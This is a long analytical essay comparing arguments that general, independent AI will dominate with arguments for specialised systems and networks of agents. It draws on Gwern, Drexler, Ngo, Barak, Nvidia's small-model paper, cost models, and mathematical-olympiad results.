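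The bottleneck argument is weakest where it assumes that a person must either approve every action or give up supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), agree that if a system needs approval for every action, either its supervisor will start approving actions without checking them or the system will lose to a less safe competitor. But a company can instead audit a system periodically, monitor it for unusual behaviour, make its actions reversible or have it stop automatically when something goes wrong. In the 100-hour example, if the person spends all 20 hours checking, and checking one step in ten is enough, the checking takes only two hours. The whole job then takes 2.8 hours, almost 36 times faster than before, with a person still in charge.

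Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that speed matters in most work. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic controls and leave people in charge of the whole plant. They expect the market to punish companies that control their AI poorly, and point to the driverless car company Cruise, which expanded more aggressively than Waymo, had a worse safety record and lost its licence. They accept that a human chess player can now hardly do better than defer to a program, but think few real jobs are like chess. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, suggests that the history of chess shows how their argument may become outdated.

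This disagreement is smaller than it looks. A system whose owner audits it once a week still chooses its own steps the rest of the time, so it is independent for the purpose of counting decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly deny that people will lose control of the goals and limits. Current practice at AI companies fits both views. Pistillo and colleagues report that people review only a tiny fraction of what agents do inside these companies, but still set the direction of research and make the major decisions about whether to go ahead.

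The bottleneck argument would therefore show that general, independent AI will make most decisions, at least routine ones. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* argues that once AI is much better than people at making decisions, people will probably hand over most decisions in which competence matters, as they may soon do with driving. Those would include important decisions, but this argument depends on AI being better at them, not just faster.

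Replacing the person also helps less when another step is slow. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, points out that clinical trials would still take years even if AI could design a perfect drug in seconds. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model a whole economy as a set of essential tasks in which the scarcest ones, the "weak links", hold back total output. Suppose a product needs two tasks and output is 1/(1/x + 1/y), where x and y are the amounts of each task done. If both start at 1, output is a half. Raising x without limit while y stays at 1 only moves output towards 1, twice its starting level.

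If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth in Jones and Tonetti's model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links disappear. The model supports Gwern's claim that the final human tasks are the most valuable to automate, and it also suggests that automating them could take decades.

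Gwern's trading algorithm is also narrow AI. The bottleneck argument favours independent systems whether or not they are general, and generality matters only when the work left to the person is varied. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the sociologist Karen Levy on truck drivers, who also inspect the truck, secure the load, make repairs, talk to customers and do paperwork. A system that can only drive leaves those tasks to a person, and only a much more general system with a body could do them.

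### Acting as a source of ability

Gwern also argues that independence makes a system more capable, as well as faster. The argument starts from the fact that an agent can behave like a tool by only answering questions. The best possible agent is therefore at least as good as the best possible tool, and better whenever some other action would help.

He then gives many examples of useful actions. While working on a question, a system can decide which parts of the input to focus on and how long to keep computing. During training, it can choose the examples it will learn most from. It can also search a database, run a program, carry out an experiment or help design its own successor.

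A system that chooses its own data can need far less of it. Suppose a researcher wants to know the load at which a metal bar breaks, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 kilograms, and has plenty of identical bars. A system that chooses the tests would try 500 kilograms first, then 250 or 750 depending on the result. Each test halves the remaining range, so ten tests narrow it to about a kilogram. A system that only receives results from loads picked at random would need about 2,000 tests to do as well on average.

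The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from human games, which made it about as strong as a professional. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, because it could explore positions that had never come up in human games.

Gwern acknowledges that such systems are harder to build and can need far more computing power to train. He calls reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". The proof also assumes that an agent has enough data to learn when it is better not to act.

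A bigger problem is that this argument uses "agent" too broadly. Many of the choices on Gwern's list happen inside the system. A chatbot gives some words of a question more weight than others, but a person still decides what to do with the answer. A medical system could choose which scans to learn from and still only advise doctors. These examples show that it is useful to let a system choose how it computes and learns, but not that it is useful to let it act in the world without approval. The argument for letting it act that way is stronger in cases like the metal bar, where a system can learn what it needs only by doing something and seeing the result.

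The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) offers a different reply in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*. He compares himself with Olga Liashchuk, a strength athlete who can carry a 300-kilogram frame. Barak is much weaker than she is, but with a forklift he is stronger. The forklift supplies the strength and has no goals of its own. He thinks language models can supply intelligence in the same way, to a person or to an AI agent.

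Barak's argument relies on how developers train these models. They spend most of the computing power on predicting how text continues, using a fixed collection of data. This training can involve trillions of small corrections to the model, and he argues that no system could make that many if it had to act and wait for a reward each time. The further training that turns the model into a chatbot or a trading agent is a light "adapter". He put the predictor's share of the computing at 99.9%.

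Barak doesn't dispute that agents are useful or that companies will build them, but he denies that most of their intelligence comes from being agents. On his view, many competing agents could share the same underlying model, which he thinks makes a world with many powerful agents more likely than one with a single dominant agent.

However, the adapter's share of computing power is a poor guide to its importance. Driving lessons are a tiny fraction of what an adult has learned, but an adult cannot drive without them. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra's score on unfamiliar games rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when testers changed only its harness. In addition, Barak's figure is from 2023, and developers have since put much more computing power into reinforcement learning.

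In the discussion under Barak's post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that training a model to predict text mostly gives it intelligence without agency. But he added that such a model is very easy to turn into an agent, and that competition gives companies a reason to do so. If the adapter takes few resources to build, as Barak says, little stops them. Barak's reply therefore weakens Gwern's explanation of why agents are capable more than it weakens the prediction that they will spread.

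*Tools want to become agents*, an older forum post, suggests that a tool's own advice could have the same effect. Someone might ask a very capable tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the available resources. The AI is one of those resources, so for almost any goal the best plan may be to turn it into an agent with that goal. A commenter objected that a tool could produce its plan and stop, and the reply was that stopping doesn't restrict what the plan contains. But a person would still have to carry out the plan, so the argument mainly gives another reason why people might choose agents.

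The four measures of dominance do not include ability. If Gwern is right, agents should lead in use and spending wherever customers can recognise better results and will pay for them. If Barak is right, the largest share of the computing power used in training will go to general-purpose models that become agents only when someone adapts them.

### One system for many tasks

The argument from cost is that a general system is expensive to build but cheap to apply to one more task. Suppose it costs G to build and a to adapt to each task, while a specialised system costs s per task. For n tasks, the general system costs G + an and the specialised systems cost sn. The general system is cheaper when:

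G + an < sn, or n > G / (s − a)

If G is 1,000, s is 10 and a is 1, the break-even point is 1,000/9, or about 111.1 tasks, so the general system is cheaper from 112 tasks upwards. At 112 tasks it costs 1,112, while the specialised systems cost 1,120. At 1,000 tasks it costs 2,000, while they cost 10,000.

A single customer with three tasks would never spend 1,000 on a general system, but a developer can build one and sell it to thousands of customers. The relevant number of tasks is therefore the total across the market.

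The result depends on the gap between s, the cost of a specialised system for each task, and a, the cost of adapting the general system to each task. If a is 6 instead of 1, the general system takes 251 tasks to become cheaper overall. If s is 3 instead of 10, and a is still 1, it takes 501. If a equals s, the general system never becomes cheaper.

Adapting a general AI to a new task might take little work, and a distinction drawn by the AI researcher Richard Ngo helps explain why. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), he contrasts task-based AI, which developers train separately for each task, with generalisation-based AI, which can take on new tasks with little or no further training because of what it learned from other tasks. He compares the task-based approach to electricity, a general source of power that still needed a separate appliance for each use. The language model GPT-3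 was an early example of the generalisation-based approach, since it learned to predict text and could then translate or answer questions.

With task-based AI, every new task takes roughly *s*. With generalisation-based AI, it takes *a*, which may be no more than the time needed to write an instruction. Ngo also thinks that some jobs offer too little data to train a specialist. His example is running a large company, where the results of a decision can take years to appear. For a job like that, *s* is effectively infinite, and a general system is the only option.

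*Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right*, an essay on an internet forum, takes this argument much further. It claims that the leading models are the best systems for every task AI can do well, with a few exceptions such as Go. Developers of specialised medical or legal systems may get ahead for a few months, but the next general model catches up and improves at everything else too. It concludes that developers should spend as much computing power as they can on "one mega model".

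The essay attributes human specialisation to human limits. A lawyer cannot copy a doctor's training, and nobody lives long enough to learn every profession. An AI that learned contract law could pass the skill on by copying the numbers that make up the model. The essay concludes that a market of separate AI specialists would make as little sense as trade between the two halves of a brain.

Several commenters replied that every job still needs its own context, including a company's internal documents, its customers' preferences and other private information. A model can take in only so much text at once, so an AI prepared for one job may have no room for what it needs in another. The essay's author answered that there is usually not much of this information, because people become competent in most jobs within six months to three years and spend much of that time learning general professional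 skills that the AI would already have. One commenter came to expect a single model that could quickly learn any job, but not one that knew every job at once.

They were arguing about *a*, the cost of adaptation in the formula. Even under the commenter's version, a general system would be the cheaper option as long as learning each job was cheap, but it wouldn't be the single unified intelligence that the essay describes.

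The weakest step is to treat s as fixed and leave out the cost of running the systems. A large model usually costs more per use. If d is the extra cost per use and u is the number of uses per task, the break-even point becomes G / (s − a − du). In the earlier example, if d is 0.001 and each task has 5,000 uses, the general system needs 251 tasks to break even. At 9,000 or more uses per task, it never becomes cheaper. So the argument works best for a wide range of tasks that each come up fairly rarely, and worst for one task that a company repeats millions of times.

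General models can also make specialists cheaper. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, which means briefly training it further on examples of a single task. The forum essay argues for one large model by citing the "bitter lesson", the AI researcher Rich Sutton's observation that methods that rely on more computing power keep beating methods that build in human expertise. *The Case for Artificial Manifold Intelligence* defends fine-tuning against this objection. A fine-tuned specialist also learns from data and contains no hand-written rules, so Sutton's observation doesn't count against it. If anything, the paper suggests, requiring one model to do everything is an extra constraint that developers have chosen to impose.

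This is a good answer to the argument based on Sutton, but someone has to pay for a general model before anyone can fine-tune it into a specialist. Specialists could therefore be used more than general models, even if training the general models took more computing power.

Miessler (2026), in *Why I Believe in SOTA Models Over Custom Ones*, doubts that narrow tasks are as narrow as they look. Even to label an email as urgent, a model may need to consider the recipient's job, the sender's tone and the terms of a contract. He expects general models to become cheaper rather than be replaced by specialised ones.

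Some evidence supports the claim about price. Raffel, in *When will language models be good enough?*, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, it falls to an eighth in two years. Raffel concludes that a good enough model may be much smaller than today's leading ones. That would be a problem for companies that depend on selling the largest models, but a small model can still be general, as a cheap chatbot that handles a hundred everyday tasks would be.

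If the cost argument is right, general AI would dominate spending and use across the many tasks too small to justify their own systems. It might also dominate computing power, though cheaper models could reduce its share. The argument doesn't show that this AI would be independent, since a general chatbot spreads its cost over many tasks just as well as an agent does. Eric Drexler accepts that general abilities are useful but expects companies to deliver them through many specialised services.

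### Language as a universal interface

People already use language to organise most office work. Managers give instructions in it, and companies keep their rules, contracts and records in it. A system that understands language can therefore take a new goal without a programmer, learn a procedure from the manual staff use, and ask a colleague when it is unclear. This argument shares Landgrebe and Smith's claim that useful work requires language, but not their conclusion that machines can't master it.

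A common language also reduces engineering work. If a company has 20 programs that need to exchange information, building a separate link between each pair takes 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 links. If every program can send and receive ordinary text, engineers need to build only 20 connections, one for each program. Staff can also use the same text without learning anything new.

In his forklift post, Barak goes further and says that almost any problem people can pose in digital form can be turned into one of continuing a sequence. He imagines giving a future model all of a year's physics papers and asking it to predict the next one. To do this well, the model would have to do physics.

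Language therefore supports the cost argument by lowering a, the cost of adapting a general system to each task. It is also a reason to doubt that new technologies always take decades to spread. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel endorses the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's comparison of AI to skilled, enterprising immigrants, who can start work quickly without anyone redesigning the economy around them. An AI with the same abilities should be able to do so too.

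Patel uses this comparison to criticise the AI of the time. He thought companies outside software had been slow to adopt it because the models lacked necessary abilities, and that talk of slow adoption was an excuse. He still expected AGI within a decade or two. The comparison shows that language is not enough, because a newcomer who speaks the language perfectly but cannot learn the job is not much use to an employer.

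The policy researcher Seb Krier makes a more direct objection, which the forum essay quotes to criticise. He argues that most of AI's value will come from products, because someone has to adapt a model's raw power to the needs of a particular group of users, so custom engineering will remain necessary. The essay replies that product design is also a skill, and that a sufficiently general AI could learn it. That would be true of an AGI that met a demanding standard, but the reply assumes abilities that a less capable system would lack and would need the product to make up for.

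The least secure premise is that giving an instruction in ordinary language takes little effort. Such an instruction is quick to write but usually leaves a lot out. Narayanan and Kapoor note that anyone who has hired outside programmers knows how much work it takes to specify exactly what to build. They expect specifying tasks to become a larger part of people's jobs.

Liang tries to work out how much effort would remain. In his model, a job consists of many separate decisions. The person has to explain each decision that the agent cannot guess, at a cost of 1, and check every decision, at a cost of 0.05. The results of his simulation show what happens as the agent gets better at guessing:

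| Share of the person's wishes that the agent can infer | Human effort per decision |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.05 |
| 60% | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.15 |
| 99% | 0.06 |

A shared language and a good knowledge of human habits can therefore remove most of the effort. But at 99%, about five-sixths of the remaining effort is checking, and a job twice as long still takes twice the effort. These figures follow from Liang's assumptions and do not measure real workers. Automatic checking, which works for many mathematical proofs and some software, would reduce the effort per decision, but doubling the job would still double the effort because the person would have to explain whatever the agent could not guess. Liang says that effort could grow more slowly than the job if the agent learned as it went along.

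The argument from language would mainly show that people will use general AI more than other kinds, because anyone who can write a message can use it. It wouldn't show which systems will carry out the requests, since a general system can pass a request to a narrow one, as the chess club's agent does when it needs puzzles.

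## The case that specialised systems will dominate

If a general system can pass its work to narrow ones, the narrow ones might end up doing most of it. The strongest argument for specialised systems is that, although people want AI with a very wide range of abilities, no single system needs them all. A hospital can treat almost any illness even though none of its doctors can. Similarly, a collection of AI systems could cover almost every task, with each doing one kind of work cheaply and well.

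### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, gives the fullest version of this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), where he calls it comprehensive AI services. A service is a bounded task that a system does for someone, such as translating a document or designing a spacecraft. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, a conference on effective altruism, Drexler explained that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI. He avoided the usual term because people who hear it imagine a single agent.

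With a fixed list of services, a task would soon come up that none of them could do, so Drexler includes the service of developing new services. AI research itself consists of tasks, such as designing training methods and testing the results, that AI can gradually automate. Suppose a shipping company wants to spot water damage in photographs of cargo. One service would work out what the company needs and ask about anything unclear. Others would design, train and test a system, then monitor it in use and update it. The finished system would only inspect cargo, and wouldn't have to contain the services that built it.

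Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers part of the space, as a tile covers part of a floor, and broader services cover more. A new task goes to the service that fits it best. If no service covers the task, a system that specialises in learning new tasks trains a model to do it. If that fails, systems that are slower and use more resources carry out fresh research. Only the first customer for a new service has to wait while the system gathers data and trains the model. Matching tasks to services on a large scale is realistic, since the online retailer Alibaba was already using a similar method to recommend products from a catalogue of billions.

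Drexler expects specialised systems to beat a single general agent partly because many kinds of knowledge have little to do with each other. Students can learn organic chemistry without knowing anything about customer relations, so different people or machines can learn the two subjects at the same time. Engineers can also test separate components one by one and compare rival versions.

He gives the example of a translation system from 2017 that contained thousands of small "expert" networks and used only a few of them for each piece of text. During training, the experts came to specialise in different features of language, although nobody had assigned them roles. But users would still see a single translator, so the example supports dividing up work within one system more than selling separate products.

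A specialised system in Drexler's sense may have broad knowledge. His ideal translator would understand chemistry, history and psychology, because all of them help with difficult texts, but it would still be specialised because it would only translate.

Language models have made general systems look easier to build than they did in 2019. One model can now translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write software. Drexler has accepted that this weakens his argument that a single general system would be needlessly complex, but he points out that developers still adapt such models to particular jobs.

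### Ngo's objections

In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), Richard Ngo agreed with Drexler that AI services would probably replace people in most mentally demanding jobs well before anyone built a single system that was better than people at nearly everything. But he doubted that services could compete with unified agents in the long run. He argued that powerful services would be hard to make safe, and that weak ones would be hard to combine into anything as good as a unified agent.

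One of Ngo's objections is that many tasks do not divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and keep revising it. He could not see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.

Drexler's report suggests how specialised systems could do work that organisations already divide. A chemical plant needs chemists, engineers and accountants, and the people who coordinate them use only a little of what each specialist knows. The example is convincing, but the plant divides its work this way partly because no one person can learn all of it, so the same division may not be best for machines. Ngo accepts that an AGI might have separate internal parts. He expects systems that learn their own divisions to beat systems whose divisions people have to specify or understand.

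Ngo also points out that people use the same mental abilities, such as reading and planning, for most of what they do. If many services need the same abilities, it may take less work to build them once, in a single system that can pick up new tasks quickly. Drexler could reply that services can share components, and that his gap-filling systems would learn the new tasks. They would still disagree about whether learning should happen inside the system that does the job. The success of language models favours Ngo's view, since one round of general training has proved a good starting point for a wide variety of work.

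In a further objection, Ngo expects companies to remove a chief executive who cannot improve on an AI's advice, and to merge their narrow systems into one that makes the decisions. Drexler expects AI to take over decisions that depend on speed, but argues that strategic decisions leave people time to compare options and that senior managers will want to keep their authority. This dispute is mainly about independence, because a company could also let a collection of narrow services run without people.

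### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Drexler keeps general intelligence as a goal but assigns it to a collection of services. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, reject that goal in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that human intelligence, the usual model for AGI, is not general. Evolution prepared people for tasks that mattered to survival, which is why walking feels easy and chess feels hard, even though chess is much easier than walking for computers. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but he plays badly compared with programs that are not especially difficult to write.

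Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a human brain could learn anything a computer can calculate, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is true, but a person can still learn to drive, cook and keep accounts, which a chess program cannot do. This ability is generality in Chollet's sense, and it covers most of the work people want AI to do.

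They propose superhuman adaptable intelligence in place of AGI. Such a system could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, as well as learn useful tasks that people cannot do. Researchers would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. It would not have to be good at everything at once. For example, one copy might spend a week becoming the world's best reader of X-rays while another learned to schedule trains. A very flexible learning process would produce these specialised copies.

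They prefer specialists partly because resources are limited. A system with a fixed amount of energy can give very little to each task if it has to cover an enormous number of them. Training a model on one task can also make it worse at another. Their example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They doubt that a system that also folded laundry could match it, unless the system had separate parts for the two jobs.

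Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure, as many kinds of office work do. The forum post *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* overlooks this benefit when it predicts that 1,000 narrow networks would beat one general system with equal data and computing power. If the networks split the data between them, each might have to learn English from a thousandth of the text.

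The proposed measure also needs a required standard and a list of tasks, because speed means little without them. One system might reach a mediocre level in an hour and stop improving, while another takes a week but ends up better than any human. Goldfeder and colleagues don't say what makes a task useful, and they criticise OpenAI's definition of AGI because testing it would require an ever-growing set of tasks. Their own definition has a similar problem, since it covers "any task humans can do". A system that met it would also be more flexible than many definitions of AGI require. Their paper therefore makes a better case for specialised products than for specialised learners.

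### Small models and the cost of each call

The cost argument for one general system is weakest when a company repeats a single task millions of times. Suppose a company spends $50,000 on a specialist that saves one cent whenever it replaces a call to a large general model. The number of calls it needs to break even is:

$50,000 / $0.01 = 5,000,000

Falling prices make this harder. If the price of both models halves every eight months, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of how fast computing needs are falling, the saving on each call halves too. The specialist can then never save more in total than it would in about a year at the original prices.

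| Calls per day | Time to break even at constant prices | Time to break even if prices halve every eight months |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.7 years | Never |
| 10,000 | 500 days | Never |
| 100,000 | 50 days | 54 days |
| 1,000,000 | 5 days | 5 days |

With falling prices, the company needs more than about 14,000 calls a day for the specialist to ever pay for itself. Upkeep raises that threshold. If an engineer spends $2,000 worth of time on the specialist each month, the savings from the first 200,000 calls that month only cover the engineer's time.

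*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a paper by researchers at Nvidia, argues that agents offer many chances for such savings. It defines a small language model as one that runs fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device. In 2025, that meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Agents usually break a job into short, repetitive steps, such as finding a date in a document or putting a request into the exact format another program expects. These steps use only a small part of what a large model can do.

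The paper estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. For example, if a call costs 1.1 cents on the large model and 0.1 cents on the small one, using the small one saves one cent a call.

An agent can also produce the training data for its own specialised models. A company first runs the agent with a large model and records its calls to that model. The company then removes private information, groups similar requests and fine-tunes a small model for each group, which typically takes 10,000 to 100,000 examples. It repeats the process as the agent's work changes.

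The researchers state that their views are their own, but some of their evidence comes from products made by their employer, Nvidia. These include two of the small models they praise and the software they cite to show that small models are becoming easier to run. Nvidia's commercial interest is mixed, however, because it also sells the chips that run large models.

They acknowledge that a central provider may still be cheaper, because it can keep one general model busy with requests from thousands of customers, while a specialist may sit idle between calls. They say the "jury is still out" on which effect is larger. They attribute the continued use of large models partly to habit and to the estimated $57 billion already invested in the cloud infrastructure that hosts them.

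A small model may still be a generalist, able to discuss many subjects until a company fine-tunes it for one job. Most proposals also include a large model for difficult work. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends small models for most calls and large ones for problems such as complex reasoning, safety-critical judgments and very long documents.

In such a mixture, different kinds of AI can dominate by different measures. Suppose a small specialised model handles 90 of every 100 calls at 0.1 cents each, and a large general model handles the other 10 at 1.1 cents each. The small model costs 9 cents in total and the large one costs 11. The specialised model handles most of the calls, but the general model accounts for 55% of the spending.

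### General ability from a network of agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) suggest in *Distributional AGI Safety* that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents that are not individually AGI. They call this "patchwork AGI" and credit Drexler with an earlier version of the idea. In their example, one agent receives a request for a financial report. It asks a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to write and run code that analyses the trends. The first agent then combines the results into a report that no single agent could have produced alone.

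They expect cost to favour such networks, because the best general model is too expensive for most tasks and businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Shared technical standards already help agents find each other and exchange work. The network will remain sparse if connecting agents stays difficult, but if it becomes easy, a better coordinating system could suddenly make the existing agents much more capable as a group.

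But the agents in a network don't have to be specialists. Tomašev and colleagues note that they may be copies of a single model, which would make them easier to coordinate. If the four agents in the financial example were copies of one general model with different tools, their success would count in favour of general models as well as teamwork.

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, give a mathematical argument for different specialists. They call the problem with a single model the "Average Trap". Imagine a model with only one adjustable number, θ. One task goes best when θ is 0 and another when it is 10, and the error on each task is the square of the distance from its best value. If both tasks matter equally, the best compromise is 5, which gives an error of 25 on each. Two specialists would have no error at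 all. For any number of tasks, the average penalty is approximately:

Σ ½ × αₖ × Hₖ × (θ − θₖ)²

Here αₖ is task k's share of the work, θₖ is the best setting for that task, and Hₖ is how sharply the error rises as θ moves away from θₖ. In the example, each α is ½ and each H is 2, so the penalty is 25.

Real models have billions of adjustable numbers, and their input indicates which task to perform. One set of values may therefore work well for both tasks, just as one person can speak French to one colleague and German to another. The proof rules this out by assuming that different tasks have different best values and that any small change from those values makes performance worse.

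Liao and colleagues also argue that specialists need far less data. Suppose there are five tasks, each of which depends on four of the input's 20 features. Ignoring constants, their formulas imply that a single model needs (1/0.1)²⁰, or 10²⁰, examples to get its error down to 0.1, while the five specialists need only (5/0.1)⁴, or 6.25 million. The gap is this large because Liao and colleagues assume the single model treats all 20 features as relevant to every task, though a good general model could learn which four to use for each.

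The calculation also assumes that every task reaches the right specialist. Liao and colleagues later relax this assumption and find that routing gets harder with more specialists. For a neural-network router trained on a fixed amount of data, going from 4 specialists to 100 raises the upper bound on routing errors fivefold. Each error can also do 1.8 times as much damage, because the wrong specialist knows less about the task. The possible loss from routing errors is therefore nine times as large, and at some point adding specialists makes the whole system worse.

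The advantage of specialists also shrinks as tasks overlap, and disappears if they overlap completely. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that systems with several agents often fail, for example because agents misunderstand each other or nobody checks their work properly. They blame poor design and recommend adding checks after long chains of steps, before errors can spread. They cite Claude Code and Codex as early signs of success, but these products rely mainly on general models, so they are weak evidence for networks of specialists.

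### Whether a network would count as an AGI

The two-ability definition doesn't specify what an AGI must be made of, so a network could qualify if, as a whole, it could act independently and flexibly across many kinds of task and communicate in ordinary language. Not every member would need both abilities, but the members would have to preserve the meaning of a request as they passed it on. If a user asked for a quiet office and the agent that searched for one looked only at the rent, the network would not have understood the request, even if its first member communicated well.

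The network also has to pursue a goal as one system, as when an agent hires four others to write a report. A market in which thousands of agents trade services for different owners does not meet this condition, even if its members can do every human job between them. Tomašev and colleagues describe AGI in such an economy as a "state of affairs" rather than an entity. That may be a good description of the economy, but nobody could give instructions to the economy as a whole.

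Tomašev and colleagues would still count a network as AGI, in a weaker sense, if it hired people for narrow jobs but set the objectives and coordinated the work itself. They also describe, however, an agent economy in which people mainly orchestrate and verify the work. A network of that kind would lack the independence the definition requires, because people would coordinate it. As a sign of AGI, they suggest looking for networks that routinely solve problems across many fields that no member can solve alone, but they warn that there may be no clear moment when AGI arrives.

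### Whether the coordinator must be general

Ngo argued that a system coordinating services to do unfamiliar tasks would need a broad understanding of the world. He guessed that Drexler would divide this coordinator into bounded services too, which again raises the question of how well tasks can be divided.

Some of the coordination between specialised agents is narrow. If a company asks a network of agents to move its office to another city, choosing a removal firm mostly means comparing prices and dates. But one of the agents also has to take into account that the move must wait for an internet connection, that the old lease ends in June and that staff with children may not want to leave before the school year finishes. That agent needs basic knowledge of many subjects and must be able to recognise when a specialist's answer makes no sense, but it doesn't have to be an expert in any of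 them. In the terms of "Levels of AGI", a merely competent general system could direct superhuman narrow ones.

The Nvidia researchers describe a way to avoid a general coordinator: ordinary software can decide which small model to call at each step, so that every language model is a specialist. This works well for a routine job such as processing invoices. But programmers have to divide up the job beforehand, and if it changes in a way they did not expect, they have to divide it up again. The system's flexibility would then come partly from its engineers, as Deep Blue's did.

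Tomašev and colleagues think a network might not need a central coordinator if agents could find each other and buy the skills they lacked. Prices would help an agent choose between two translators, but the agent would first have to recognise that it needed one. This broad understanding could be spread among many agents, but the market would still depend on it. Even if specialists did nearly all the work of the office move, a fairly general system would probably decide whether to move in March or June.

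## General and specialised systems compared on the same work

General and specialised systems have attempted some of the same tasks, and their scores are better evidence than predictions about which should win. The longest record is in mathematics, where specialised systems led in 2024 and general-purpose language models had caught up by 2025.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 two specialised systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). AlphaProof solved the algebra and number theory problems, including one that only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither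 system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging.

AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. To train it, DeepMind had a version of Gemini, its general model, translate about a million problems into Lean. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove them, and learned from each proof that passed the check. It kept training during the contest on variations of the problems it had not yet solved. AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model with a program that reasons by fixed rules.

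People had to translate the contest problems into formal language before the systems could work on them. The systems also took up to three days on some problems, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

A year later, a version of Gemini called Deep Think solved five of the six problems. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that it read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. OpenAI got the same score with what it describes in *First Proof submissions* as a "general-purpose reasoning model".

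| Year | System | Kind | Problems solved | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Specialised | 4 of 6 | 28 |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | General, with extra mathematical training | 5 of 6 | 35 |
| 2025 | OpenAI's reasoning model | General, according to OpenAI | 5 of 6 | 35 |

The table compares results on different problems a year apart, so some of the improvement may come from progress in all kinds of AI. Specialised systems improved too. Harmonic's Aristotle, built to produce proofs in Lean, also solved five of the 2025 problems. General models had therefore matched the best specialised systems by 2025, but the Olympiad results don't show that they had overtaken them.

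Gemini was not a pure generalist either. Luong and Lockhart say DeepMind trained it further on mathematical reasoning and gave it a collection of good solutions and some hints about Olympiad problems. OpenAI claimed more generality for its model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* quotes Alexander Wei, who worked on the model, as writing that the result did not come from a "narrow, task-specific methodology". The Decoder also reported criticism that OpenAI had not disclosed the model's training data or costs, so outsiders could not check how much of the training was mathematical.

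The general models had two advantages over AlphaProof. They needed no translator, and they could do other work. In September 2025 a version of Gemini Deep Think solved 10 of 12 problems at the world finals of a university programming contest (Google DeepMind, 2025). The general models may also have been cheap to adapt. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview on an investor's website, says that three researchers spent two months on the final stage of OpenAI's effort. They could rely on the company's existing models and software, and such reuse is the reason general systems are supposed to cost less.

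### The mathematical results of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, all by a model it had not released. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives the main figures. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI counts about 234 of the 372 (63%) as fully solved, or about 6% of those attempted. The model solved special cases of another 27% of the 372. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the results. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others.

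One paper concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Mathematicians had excluded zeros from only a thin, narrowing sliver of the region where they might lie. The model excluded them from a quarter of the region, and a computer has checked the proof. This result took more than the usual procedure. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the others came from a single prompt to a single agent, and that the average one used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the most expensive version of OpenAI's chatbot.

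These results are far beyond anything AlphaProof did at the Olympiad. They favour general systems only if the model is general, and OpenAI has published little about that. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* calls it an "internal frontier model" and says the company is working to release it. Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, objects that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the model was designed or trained. He writes that it could be a step towards AGI, or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data "with no generality whatsoever". He also complains that the failure rate is unknown, but the number of problems attempted gives a fair idea of it.

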